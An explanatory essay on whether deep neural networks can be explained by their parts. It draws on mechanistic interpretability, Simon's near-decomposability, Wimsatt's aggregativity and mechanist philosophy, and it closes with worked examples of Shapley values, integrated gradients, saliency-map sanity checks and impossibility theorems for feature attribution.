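# Reductionism and Holism in Explaining Deep Neural Networks

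## What does it mean to explain a neural network by its parts?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by running the function on examples and correcting its errors. Such networks translate between languages, recognise faces and write programs, but no engineer wrote down the steps they follow. Reductionism and holism are two views about how people could understand those steps. A reductionist expects to explain a network's behaviour by its parts, their roles and their connections. A holist thinks some of the behaviour can be explained only at the level of the whole network, because the parts have no stable roles of their own.

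Most of the argument takes place in and around mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the field's aim as linking particular components and patterns of activity inside the network to specific capacities, such as translation or arithmetic. The motivation is partly practical. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that without such understanding, engineers find it hard to diagnose failures, fix them, or certify that a model is safe.

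### The pieces of a network

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are grouped into layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. A network is called "deep" if it has several layers between input and output.

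The weights start out random. In training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, the Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen called language models (networks that predict the next piece of a text) almost grown rather than written. Their makers show them tasks and let billions of numbers adjust, and the result is a model whose workings are unclear to the people who trained it.

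A neural network can represent a concept with a combination of neurons rather than a single one. Suppose two neurons have the activations (5, 3) and (3, 1) on two pictures of dogs, and (3, 5) and (1, 3) on two pictures of cats. Neither neuron separates the animals, since each outputs a 3 for one dog and one cat. But subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's gives 2 for both dogs and −2 for both cats. A fixed weighted combination like this is a direction in the layer's activations, and here it represents the distinction between dogs and cats.

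Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer adds something to this list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the token itself and each earlier one, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a layer of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. *Gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* describes how both kinds of component read from the stream through one linear projection, which picks out certain directions, and write their results back through another. A last step turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

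The final state of the stream is therefore the sum of the starting list and everything that the heads and MLP layers wrote. Each component has its own term in this sum, but that term may not capture the component's full effect. What a component in the twentieth layer writes depends on what the first nineteen layers wrote, so removing one term will usually change others.

### A network small enough to read

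Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

first neuron = max(0, x)

second neuron = max(0, −x)

output = first neuron + second neuron

For x = 3 the neurons have activations 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −5 they have activations 0 and 5, and the output is 5. The network computes the absolute value of x. The first neuron's activation equals the size of the input when the input is positive, and the second's equals it when the input is negative. Each is otherwise zero, so adding them gives the absolute value.

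This is a full explanation by parts, and it can be tested. If the first neuron has the role described, switching it off (an ablation) should bring the output to zero for every positive input and change nothing for negative ones, and it does. The explanation also applies to inputs nobody has tried.

A reductionist explanation must describe how the neurons are connected as well as what each one responds to. If we change one outgoing weight so that the output becomes the first neuron minus the second, the network returns x unchanged. Its behaviour is different even though both neurons respond to exactly the same inputs as before.

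The example comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which used the absolute value because it has such a simple solution in ReLU neurons, and because a network cannot compute it without using the ReLU. (In an earlier version of the experiment, where the network only had to pass its inputs through, training could set the biases so high that the neurons never reached the bend in the function.)

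### Why a full list of weights is not an explanation

Researchers know every weight of a large model they have trained, just as they know the weights in the little network above. They can record every activation, repeat a run exactly, and alter any number at any point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find it strange that researchers have more access to their object of study than any physicist or biologist, yet this access does not give them understanding. They borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches the goal, and the physical or mathematical implementation of the algorithm. Researchers can inspect essentially all of a neural network's implementation, but they don't know its algorithm.

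Neural networks are hard to explain by their parts partly because they have so many. GPT-2 XL, an early language model that is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. *The Story So Far* puts a modern system at millions of neurons and trillions of weights. A person who worked through the arithmetic by hand would get the right output without learning why the network produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. In their view, an explanation has to be shorter than the observations it accounts for, in a way that helps someone understand them. The second condition rules out a zip file, which compresses data without explaining it.

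Size is only part of what makes a neural network hard to explain. A large computer program also has more lines than anyone can hold in mind, but its programmers divided it into routines with names and purposes, and a newcomer can use those divisions to understand it. Training a network includes no such step. Any weights that give a low error will do, whether or not the network divides into parts with separate functions.

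Computing the absolute values of many numbers at once with the clean design takes two neurons for each number. The researchers behind the toy example trained a network with fewer hidden neurons than input numbers, on data in which most of the numbers were zero at any one time. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the trained network shared its neurons among the inputs, so that several neurons jointly computed one output. This is an example of what the superposition hypothesis proposes, that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The researchers could still trace how the shared neurons computed the outputs, which seems to favor reductionism, though the survey cautions that the tracing holds only for the toy network they inspected.

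### Reductionism, holism and emergence

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism" because researchers understand each individual part but not the system. They argue that the right variables are generally not neurons or weights but features, which researchers have to posit and then discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles. They reject the idea that the lowest-level description automatically brings understanding. This is not holism in the sense that matters here, because a reductionist can agree with all of it and still look for better parts.

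*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes and questions the most extreme form of reductionism about neural networks. In this view, a network's whole computation consists of atoms, each atom represents a feature that a person can interpret, and a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Few people need to believe a claim this strong to do useful work on networks.

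A network's behaviour supervenes on its weights, architecture and input, which means that the behaviour cannot differ unless at least one of them does. Holists do not deny this, but they can appeal to weak emergence, in which the behaviour of a whole is determined by its parts but hard to predict from them. Markets and flocks of birds are the usual examples. Somebody who knows how each bird steers may be unable to predict the flock's shape without running a simulation.

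A strongly emergent property is one that the parts and their arrangement do not fix even in principle, so no one could derive it even with every weight and unlimited time to calculate. Nothing suggests that a network's outputs are emergent in this sense. Copying the weights to another machine and feeding in the same input produces the same output, apart from rounding error. People who call a network's abilities emergent can defend only the weak sense, which is compatible with reductionism. Weak emergence becomes a problem for reductionists only if the abilities remain hard to foresee from the parts after researchers have found the best way to divide the network into parts.

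### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The network is nothing but its parts" can mean at least four things:

- The parts fix the output.
- The parts have stable roles.
- The described parts reproduce the behaviour.
- A person can follow the description.

Reductionists and holists agree that a network's parts determine its output. A chatbot may reply differently to the same question, normally because each token is drawn at random according to the network's scores, but the weights and the text so far determine those scores. The two sides disagree about the other three.

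A part has a stable role if it does the same job across the range of inputs, so what a researcher learns about it from some examples holds for the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding (2023), give three conditions that a pattern of activations must meet to represent a property, rather than merely respond to it. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it damages performance. Misrepresentation must also be possible, which means a researcher should be able to insert the pattern and make the network treat an input as having a property it lacks. The first neuron of the absolute-value network meets all three conditions. It tracks the size of positive inputs, ablating it ruins the output for them, and forcing it to 4 when the input is 0 makes the network output 4, as it would for an input of 4.

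After labelling every part of a network, a researcher can test whether the descriptions together reproduce its behaviour by replacing each part with what its label implies, running the result, and comparing it with the original. Labels that are each roughly right can still fail this test, because their omissions may add up. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised a similar worry in Hindustan Times: a neuron that responds to pointed objects might also contribute to something quite different when it fires together with another neuron, and a correct label for its main function would not reveal this.

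A description can also predict a network's outputs correctly over the range tested and still be wrong about its parts. Suppose a different network has two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, x + 1), and its output is twice the first, minus the second, plus 1. For every x from −1 upwards, this network also outputs the absolute value of x. Someone who tested it only on that range could describe it as "one neuron for positive inputs, one for negative" and predict every output there correctly. But at x = 0.5 that description implies activations of 0.5 and 0, while the actual activations are 0.5 and 1.5. Testing the network at x = −3 would reveal the mistake, because it outputs 1 where the description predicts 3.

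Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. Only explanatory faithfulness gives much reason to trust an explanation on inputs where no one has checked it. Researchers still have to choose how close a match to require and how to measure it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this choice depends on what the explanation is for. Guaranteeing safety, for example, requires more precision than roughly steering the model.

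A description of a network can be accurate without being understandable to a person. For example, a complete copy of the weights reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly but doesn't help a person understand it. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes the related point that a network's computation might divide into atomic variables, many of which don't correspond to any concept that people find interpretable. Reductionism would then be true of the network but of limited use to us.

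Two bad arguments confuse these claims. The first is that networks are not really opaque because researchers know every weight. This treats the fact that the parts fix the output as if it meant that a person can follow the description. The second is that large networks have no parts with stable roles because nobody can currently follow such a network. A person who accepts stable roles and faithful reproduction, and doubts only that a human could understand a description with ten million entries, is a pessimist about human understanding, not a holist.

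### Decomposing, proposing roles, testing

The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into components, propose a role for each, and test those roles. All three steps took a few lines for the absolute-value network. The components were neurons, their proposed roles were "size if positive" and "size if negative", and the test was an ablation.

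Every step is harder in a large model, and failed tests are harder to interpret. If a proposed role fails, the researcher may have guessed the wrong role for a well-chosen component, or may have drawn the boundaries so badly that no simple role would fit. Researchers also need to be clear about what the components are supposed to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) therefore argues against treating the study of outward behaviour as inferior to the study of mechanisms, since behavioural work identifies the phenomena that mechanisms must explain and describes them in detail. "It computes the absolute value" is a precise description of what needs explaining. To explain "it can translate", a researcher would first have to find out which languages and sentences the model handles, and how it fails on the others.

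The most obvious way to divide a neural network is into the parts its architecture supplies, such as neurons, attention heads and layers. These parts have exact boundaries that every researcher can agree on, and the network computes with them. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* reports that neurons, weights and attention heads often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles, and it counts the choice of decomposition among the field's core open problems. One neuron may respond to things that seem unrelated, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. Hindustan Times mentions a well-known example from an image model, a neuron that fired for both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. One concept may also involve many neurons. *The Story So Far* gives a schematic example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat" while neurons 1 and 3 together mean "chair",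 so there is no good answer to what neuron 1 means on its own.

For several years many researchers took this as a reason to abandon the neuron and look for other units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) aimed to break a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, and looked for them among directions in a layer's activations. It is now less certain that neurons are the wrong unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that concepts need not line up with single neurons, but report that MLP neurons do as well, by one measure, as the units meant to replace them.

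A holist can read the same history as a sign that there may be no good way to divide a network into parts. Holism requires that, for some of the network's behaviour, no decomposition yields parts with stable roles. The trouble with using neurons as the parts counts against only one decomposition, so it does not establish holism.

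## When does explaining a system by its parts succeed?

Nobody can try every possible way of dividing a neural network, so it would help to know what makes a system divisible. Scientists and philosophers studied this question for decades before deep learning, mostly with organisms, brains and economies in mind.

### Weak and strong links

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gave the best-known answer in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out within hours, while the differences between rooms take days to disappear.

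A building with two rooms, A and B, each containing two cubicles, is enough to show the effect. Each entry below is the rate, in degrees per hour, at which one cubicle warms for each degree by which the other is warmer.

Weak links between the rooms:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

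Strong links between the rooms:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

Suppose the cubicles start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees. With weak links, A1 and A2 are at about 24.3 and 24.1 degrees after two hours. Someone who ignored room B would have predicted 25.1 and 24.9, less than a degree too high. With strong links, all four cubicles are within a hundredth of a degree of 15 after two hours, but someone who ignored room B would still predict about 25 for room A, ten degrees too high.

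Simon stated that each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. In the building with weak links, predicting room A's temperature over the next few days requires the average temperature of room B but not the temperature of each cubicle in it.

How weak the links must be depends on how much error one will accept. Simon used ε for the largest link allowed between blocks, and noted that fewer systems qualify when ε is smaller. The grouping also matters. If A1 had a strong link to B1, and A2 to B2, with weak links everywhere else, the rooms would be poor units, but the pairs A1–B1 and A2–B2 would be good ones. In the second table no regrouping helps, because the links between all pairs of cubicles are equally strong.

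We can still calculate how a system behaves when its parts are strongly linked. Four equations give every temperature in the second building exactly. But studying room A, then room B, and combining the two results doesn't work.

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, yet thought them common in nature. He explained this with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who are often interrupted. Tempus assembles each thousand-part watch as a single unit, which falls apart if he is interrupted before finishing it. Hora builds stable groups of ten and combines them, so an interruption destroys only the group she is working on. If each added part carries a one in a hundred chance of interruption, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon concluded that the complex things that have had time to evolve are those with stable intermediate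 forms.

It isn't clear that this argument applies to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together from start to finish, rather than assembling the network from pieces that would fall apart if the process were interrupted. If trained networks are nearly decomposable, the reason is probably something else, such as structure in the task.

Simon also left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because we fail to notice the parts that aren't. Interpretability researchers have the same problem. They publish the circuits they manage to isolate, so their successes are weak evidence of how much of the network divides as neatly.

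Non-linearity is a further difficulty. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his work, notes that it causes trouble for near-decomposability and that the 1962 paper does not discuss it. A single neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1) illustrates the problem. Raising x from 0 to 1 has no effect on the neuron's activation when y is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when y is 1. The link from x therefore has strength 0 in one context and 1 in the other, so no fixed number in the table can describe it. Two parts of a network could look independent on every input a researcher tried and still interact strongly on another.

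### When the whole is a mere sum

Near-decomposability concerns how strongly parts interact. The philosopher William Wimsatt asked a different question, which was when a property of a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. In *Aggregativity* (1997), Wimsatt set four conditions for this:

- Exchanging parts with one another, or with similar parts from elsewhere, leaves the property unchanged.
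- Adding or removing parts changes the property only in amount.
- Taking the system apart and reassembling it in a different grouping leaves the property unchanged.
- The parts neither help nor hinder one another, so their contributions simply add up.

The mass of a heap of sand meets all four conditions for any practical purpose, but the heap's stability does not, because it depends on where the grains are.

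Even very small neural networks fail these conditions. One network in the previous section returned x by subtracting the neuron max(0, −x) from the neuron max(0, x). Swapping the two neurons while leaving their outgoing weights in place makes the network return −x. Removing the subtracted neuron from the original network makes it return 0 for every negative input, which is a different function rather than a scaled-down version of the original. Layers can't be regrouped freely either, since adding 1 and then doubling turns 3 into 8, while doubling first gives 7. The neuron max(0, x + y − 1) violates the condition on adding up because x = 1 and y = 1 activate it together, but neither does alone.

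Wimsatt called a property emergent if it depends on how a system's parts are organised, and he regarded emergence in this sense as consistent with reduction. By this standard, almost everything a neural network does is emergent, as is a bicycle's ability to steer. Showing that a network's behaviour is more than a sum therefore shows that the organisation of its parts matters, which reductionists already believe.

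The conditions are more useful as a check on overconfidence. Wimsatt warned in a 2006 paper that people easily exaggerate how far a system is merely the sum of its parts, for instance by relying on approximations, or by assuming that a division into parts that works in some circumstances also works in others. A researcher who ablates two parts separately and adds the effects makes this assumption. If x = y = 1 in the last example, removing either input lowers the neuron's activation from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, but removing both inputs lowers the activation by only 1.

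### How mechanists find parts

Philosophers known as new mechanists try to describe how biologists and neuroscientists explain something by its parts. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) summarises their work and applies it to explainable AI (XAI). On their account, a mechanism consists of parts organised so that their activities together produce a behaviour. Scientists explain the behaviour by showing what the parts are, what each one does, and how they fit together.

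In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two steps in explaining a system by its parts. Decomposition breaks the system's behaviour into simpler operations, or the system itself into components. Localization matches the operations to the components. Sometimes scientists can observe a component directly, and sometimes they infer from indirect evidence that something in the system performs the operation.

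Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers. A researcher might break the task into adding the units, carrying, and adding the tens, and then look for neurons that do the carrying. If there are none, the researcher may have listed the wrong operations, because the network learned to add some other way. The missing neurons alone don't show that addition belongs to the network as a whole. Mechanists expect to revise their lists of operations and parts repeatedly as experimental results come in.

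Explaining a system by its parts also requires a test for whether a component belongs to the mechanism. The skull, for example, is part of the head but not part of the mechanism for memory. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it is part of the system, if intervening on the component can change the behaviour, and if intervening on the behaviour can change what the component does. Neuroscientists intervene on a component when they damage a brain region and look for a deficit, and on a behaviour when they give a person a task and record which regions become active.

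Both kinds of experiment are easy to run on the absolute-value network. The neuron max(0, x) has already passed the first, ablation, and it passes the second because a positive input activates it. A third neuron that also computed max(0, x) but had an outgoing weight of zero would fail Craver's test, because switching it off would not change the network's output. It would still activate whenever the input was positive, so a researcher who only recorded activations would think it was involved.

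A fixed constant in a network fails Craver's test because no input changes it, even though removing it may change every output. The test classes it as a background condition, just as a heartbeat is necessary for reading but isn't part of how people read. That seems a little too strict for neural networks, where the biases hold some of what the network learns in training. Critics have also questioned whether anyone can intervene on a whole behaviour separately from its parts. In a network, the usual way to start the behaviour is to change the input, which reaches the parts first.

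This account does not require the parts to be independent. Rabiza notes that a mechanism can contain forks, joins, cycles and non-linear interactions. A mechanist can accept that a network fails all of Wimsatt's conditions and still explain it, provided the interactions can be described.

### What would have to be true for holism

Simon thought that a person could be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice. This "pragmatic" holism requires only weak emergence. The view at issue here requires more, since pragmatic holism would apply even to a large computer program that nobody has yet had time to read.

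In a passage that Wimsatt quotes, the biologist Richard Levins contrasted systems whose parts scientists can fully specify in isolation with systems whose subsystems evolved together. In an evolved system, he wrote, the components "are not even obviously separable", and it may be hard to decide what the relevant components are. Trained networks resemble evolved systems in one respect, since their parts develop together under a single measure of error.

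But a network can have parts that aren't obvious. For the holist to be right about some behaviour, however the network is divided, each part's contribution would have to depend on the detailed state of so much of the rest that no description of the part's job holds from one input to the next. Even a summary of the rest, like the average temperature of room B, would not be enough to determine what the part does.

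Dependence on context is a problem for reductionism only when there is a great deal of it and it doesn't follow a simple rule. In a network of a hundred neurons that are each either on or off, for example, one neuron's effect might depend on the exact state of the other ninety-nine, with no pattern to it. A full account of that neuron's role would then have to cover 2⁹⁹ cases, and would be as complicated as the behaviour it was supposed to explain. If the effect depended on only one other neuron, the account would have to cover just two cases.

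A system that is impossible to summarise can still be explained by its parts. Simon pointed out that a structure with no redundancy is its own simplest description. A network that had memorised a million random labels, using one neuron for each, would be such a structure, because no short account could reproduce the labels. But every neuron would have a stable role, so a long list of those roles would explain the network.

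The holist claim that no division of a network into parts can explain it is hard to prove by experiment, because researchers can only try some divisions. Reductionists may be tempted to answer every failure by promising that a better division exists. The dispute becomes testable once both sides specify how accurate the description of each part's role must be, and on which inputs.

### Applying the tests to neural networks

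Kästner and Crook (2024) make a complaint that sounds holist in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They say that most work on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, with separate methods for separate situations. One method might show which parts of an input influenced a decision, and another how the input would have to change to alter the decision. They think these methods can be useful, but that adding up their results does not explain how the trained system works as a whole.

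One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When people stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the influential part of the image would point to the label, but it would not explain why the label determined the classification instead of the fruit. Researchers who examined the model's interior found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to understand and to predict in other images.

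Kästner and Crook instead recommend the mechanists' programme of decomposition, localization and experiment. They call the resulting explanations "holistic" because these should capture the model's entire functional structure, and they say this need not conflict with reductionist methods. In the terms used here, they are reductionists who want explanations to cover all the parts and their organisation, and object to explanations that cover only a few parts.

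Their main evidence is a study from 2020 and 2021 of how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the first five convolutional layers and sorted the neurons into families such as lines, curves and colour contrasts. They traced the curve detectors' connections back to the input and found that simple edge filters feed into detectors for short line segments, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors. Because the neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects, they also tested them on artificial curves. The neurons responded to these regardless of their colour or whether they were filled in.

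Finally, one of the researchers rebuilt the circuit by setting its weights by hand to match this description. The rebuilt circuit responded to test images much as the original did. Philosophers call this step recomposition, and Kästner and Crook regard it as a severe test, one that a false description would probably have failed. It is better evidence than a set of plausible labels because it checks the connections as well as the neurons.

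The study covers only around one percent of the network, though. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, while Rabiza puts InceptionV1 at between five and six million in 22 layers. Curves are also a favourable case, because people had concepts of edges and lines long before they built the network, and the early layers of an image model are close to the pixel input. Kästner and Crook ask for an explanation of the whole system, which their best example does not provide.

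They consider the objection that neural networks cannot be divided into parts with different functions. They reply that functions need not match neurons or layers, that decomposability comes in degrees, and that only serious attempts will show how decomposable a given network is. They add that the evidence so far suggests networks are decomposable enough for the work to be valuable. This is a reasonable defence of doing the research, but it does not show that the research will yield the complete explanations they think safety requires. A network could be decomposable enough to make the research valuable without being decomposable enough to explain completely.

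Their reply on size is stronger. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, too many for anyone to inspect one by one, but the same patterns may recur many times. In InceptionV1, many neurons detect the same shape at different angles, so one description covers the whole group. Simon had similarly observed that hierarchical systems tend to use a few kinds of subsystem in many arrangements. Kästner and Crook also think networks should be easier to explain than brains, because researchers have every connection weight and can run any experiment they like.

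Rabiza agrees with most of this and defends it against stricter mechanists, who might say that a neural network is not a mechanism at all. A mechanistic explanation should describe real components, and a network is a piece of mathematics that can run on many kinds of hardware. He answers that an account of a network's functions can serve as a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out physical detail. The sketch is enough here because the question is how the computation divides into parts, and swapping one chip for another does not change that.

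He is more doubtful that dividing a system into parts works at scale. He writes that complex networks often resemble non-decomposable systems, where what each component does depends heavily on its interactions with many others. He thinks researchers may be able to find only small, localised mechanisms, and suggests using a network's overall pattern of connections to explain what can't be divided into parts. He also cites the philosopher Kathleen Creel's point that a part-by-part account may not reveal the general rules a system follows. For example, someone could know what every routine in a program does without realising that the program plays chess. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that any network behaviour lacks parts with stable roles, and Rabiza doesn't say they do.

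Ayonrinde and Jaburi are optimistic about explaining networks, although they called them an example of the pitfalls of reductionism. They hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They argue that the world has regularities, that training data inherits these, and that a network that does well on new examples must have captured some of them in its internal structure. An explanation can then be right or wrong about that structure, and is more than a plausible story about the outputs.

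They set a demanding standard for mechanistic explanations, which must concern the network itself and not the product built around it. Such an explanation must also refer to things that really exist in the network, trace the causal chain from input to output without gaps, and be open to refutation by experiment. They accept that explanations of some networks will be disappointing, since a model may have memorised its answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

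The argument is weakest in its step from structure to parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "structure" to mean that a short description can reproduce the observations. Their example is a pendulum, whose position over time follows from one equation and its starting conditions. That equation describes the motion of the pendulum as a whole, without dividing it into components with separate functions. A network could likewise have captured a regularity in the world without storing it in any separable part, so a holist could accept their whole argument about generalisation.

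They also acknowledge that accurate low-level explanations may be difficult, or even impossible, to turn into higher-level ones, and they compare this to the open question of whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics. They say that the field depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems like these, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. They offer no arguments for either form and leave it to others to prove or refute them.

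## What does dividing an output among its inputs explain?

Feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a loan applicant's income, a number for its share of the network's output. It would highlight the label on the apple that CLIP misclassified. Researchers usually display the numbers for an image as a heat map over it, called a saliency map.

Feature attribution divides a network's output among its inputs without breaking the network itself into parts. It matters to the dispute over reductionism because people often treat a list of each input's share as an account of how the network produced the output.

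### Shapley values and integrated gradients

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to model predictions under the name SHAP. The players are now the input features. Let f(S) be the output when the inputs in a set S have their actual values and all the others have stand-in values that represent absence, known as the baseline. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

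φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what input i adds to the output when the inputs in S are already present. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly those inputs come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what i adds, over every order in which one could switch the inputs on.

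Lundberg and Lee proved that this formula is the only one that gives additive shares with three properties. The shares add up to the output (measured from the baseline), an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every context.

If two inputs are both on and the baseline is zero, they can be added in two orders. The value assigned to each input is the average of what it adds to the output when it comes first and when it comes second.

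| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither input on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one input on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both inputs on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What an input adds if it comes first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What an input adds if it comes second | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each input | ½ | ½ | 0 |

AND needs both inputs and OR needs only one, yet their inputs receive the same shares. For XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is on, both shares are zero, as they would be for a network that ignored its inputs and always output 0. The shares add up to the output in every case, but they do not show how the inputs interact.

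Integrated gradients is the other standard method. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly, and it can miss inputs that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero. Their method instead adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x:

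IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. The baseline for an image is typically a black picture, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually give a good approximation.

Integrated gradients does no better on the logical functions. If we extend these functions to values between off and on, using xy for AND, x + y − xy for OR and x + y − 2xy for XOR, the method gives the same shares as in the table.

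The two methods can also disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, and the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. They had proposed axioms to narrow the choice and claimed that only integrated gradients satisfied them, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. People can prove that a method is unique once they agree on the axioms, but they can't settle by proof which axioms to adopt.

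### Do saliency maps depend on the network?

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a picture of a bird looks convincing even if it has nothing to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a map depends on the network.

In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests. They ran the tests on an Inception v3 model for photographs and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

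Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shapes appear in its maps.

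Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have accepted them as explanations.

In the eight years since these results, researchers have adopted the tests as a routine check. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified existing methods to make them more sensitive to the weights, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applied the weight test to a new image model. But passing shows only that a map depends on what the network learned. The map can still mislead people about what the network would do if an input changed.

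### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this second problem is unavoidable for a large class of methods, including all that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's shares add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output on the baseline. When a model is a sum of functions of one input each, a linear method, in their sense, gives each input the share it would get from its own function alone.

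A network with one input shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 2, and compare two models:

- Model A outputs x/2.
- Model B outputs 3x up to x = 1, and 5 − 2x after that.

A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so any complete method gives x a share of 1 in both. But raising x slightly from 2 increases A's output and reduces B's, so a user cannot tell from the attribution which way to move the input.

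The theorem generalises this under two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with any chosen behaviour in that neighbourhood and simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, a user trying to distinguish any two behaviours near the actual input from the attribution alone cannot guarantee a better trade-off between the two kinds of error than random guessing. The proof constructs two models that receive the same attribution but differ in the behaviour the user wants to detect.

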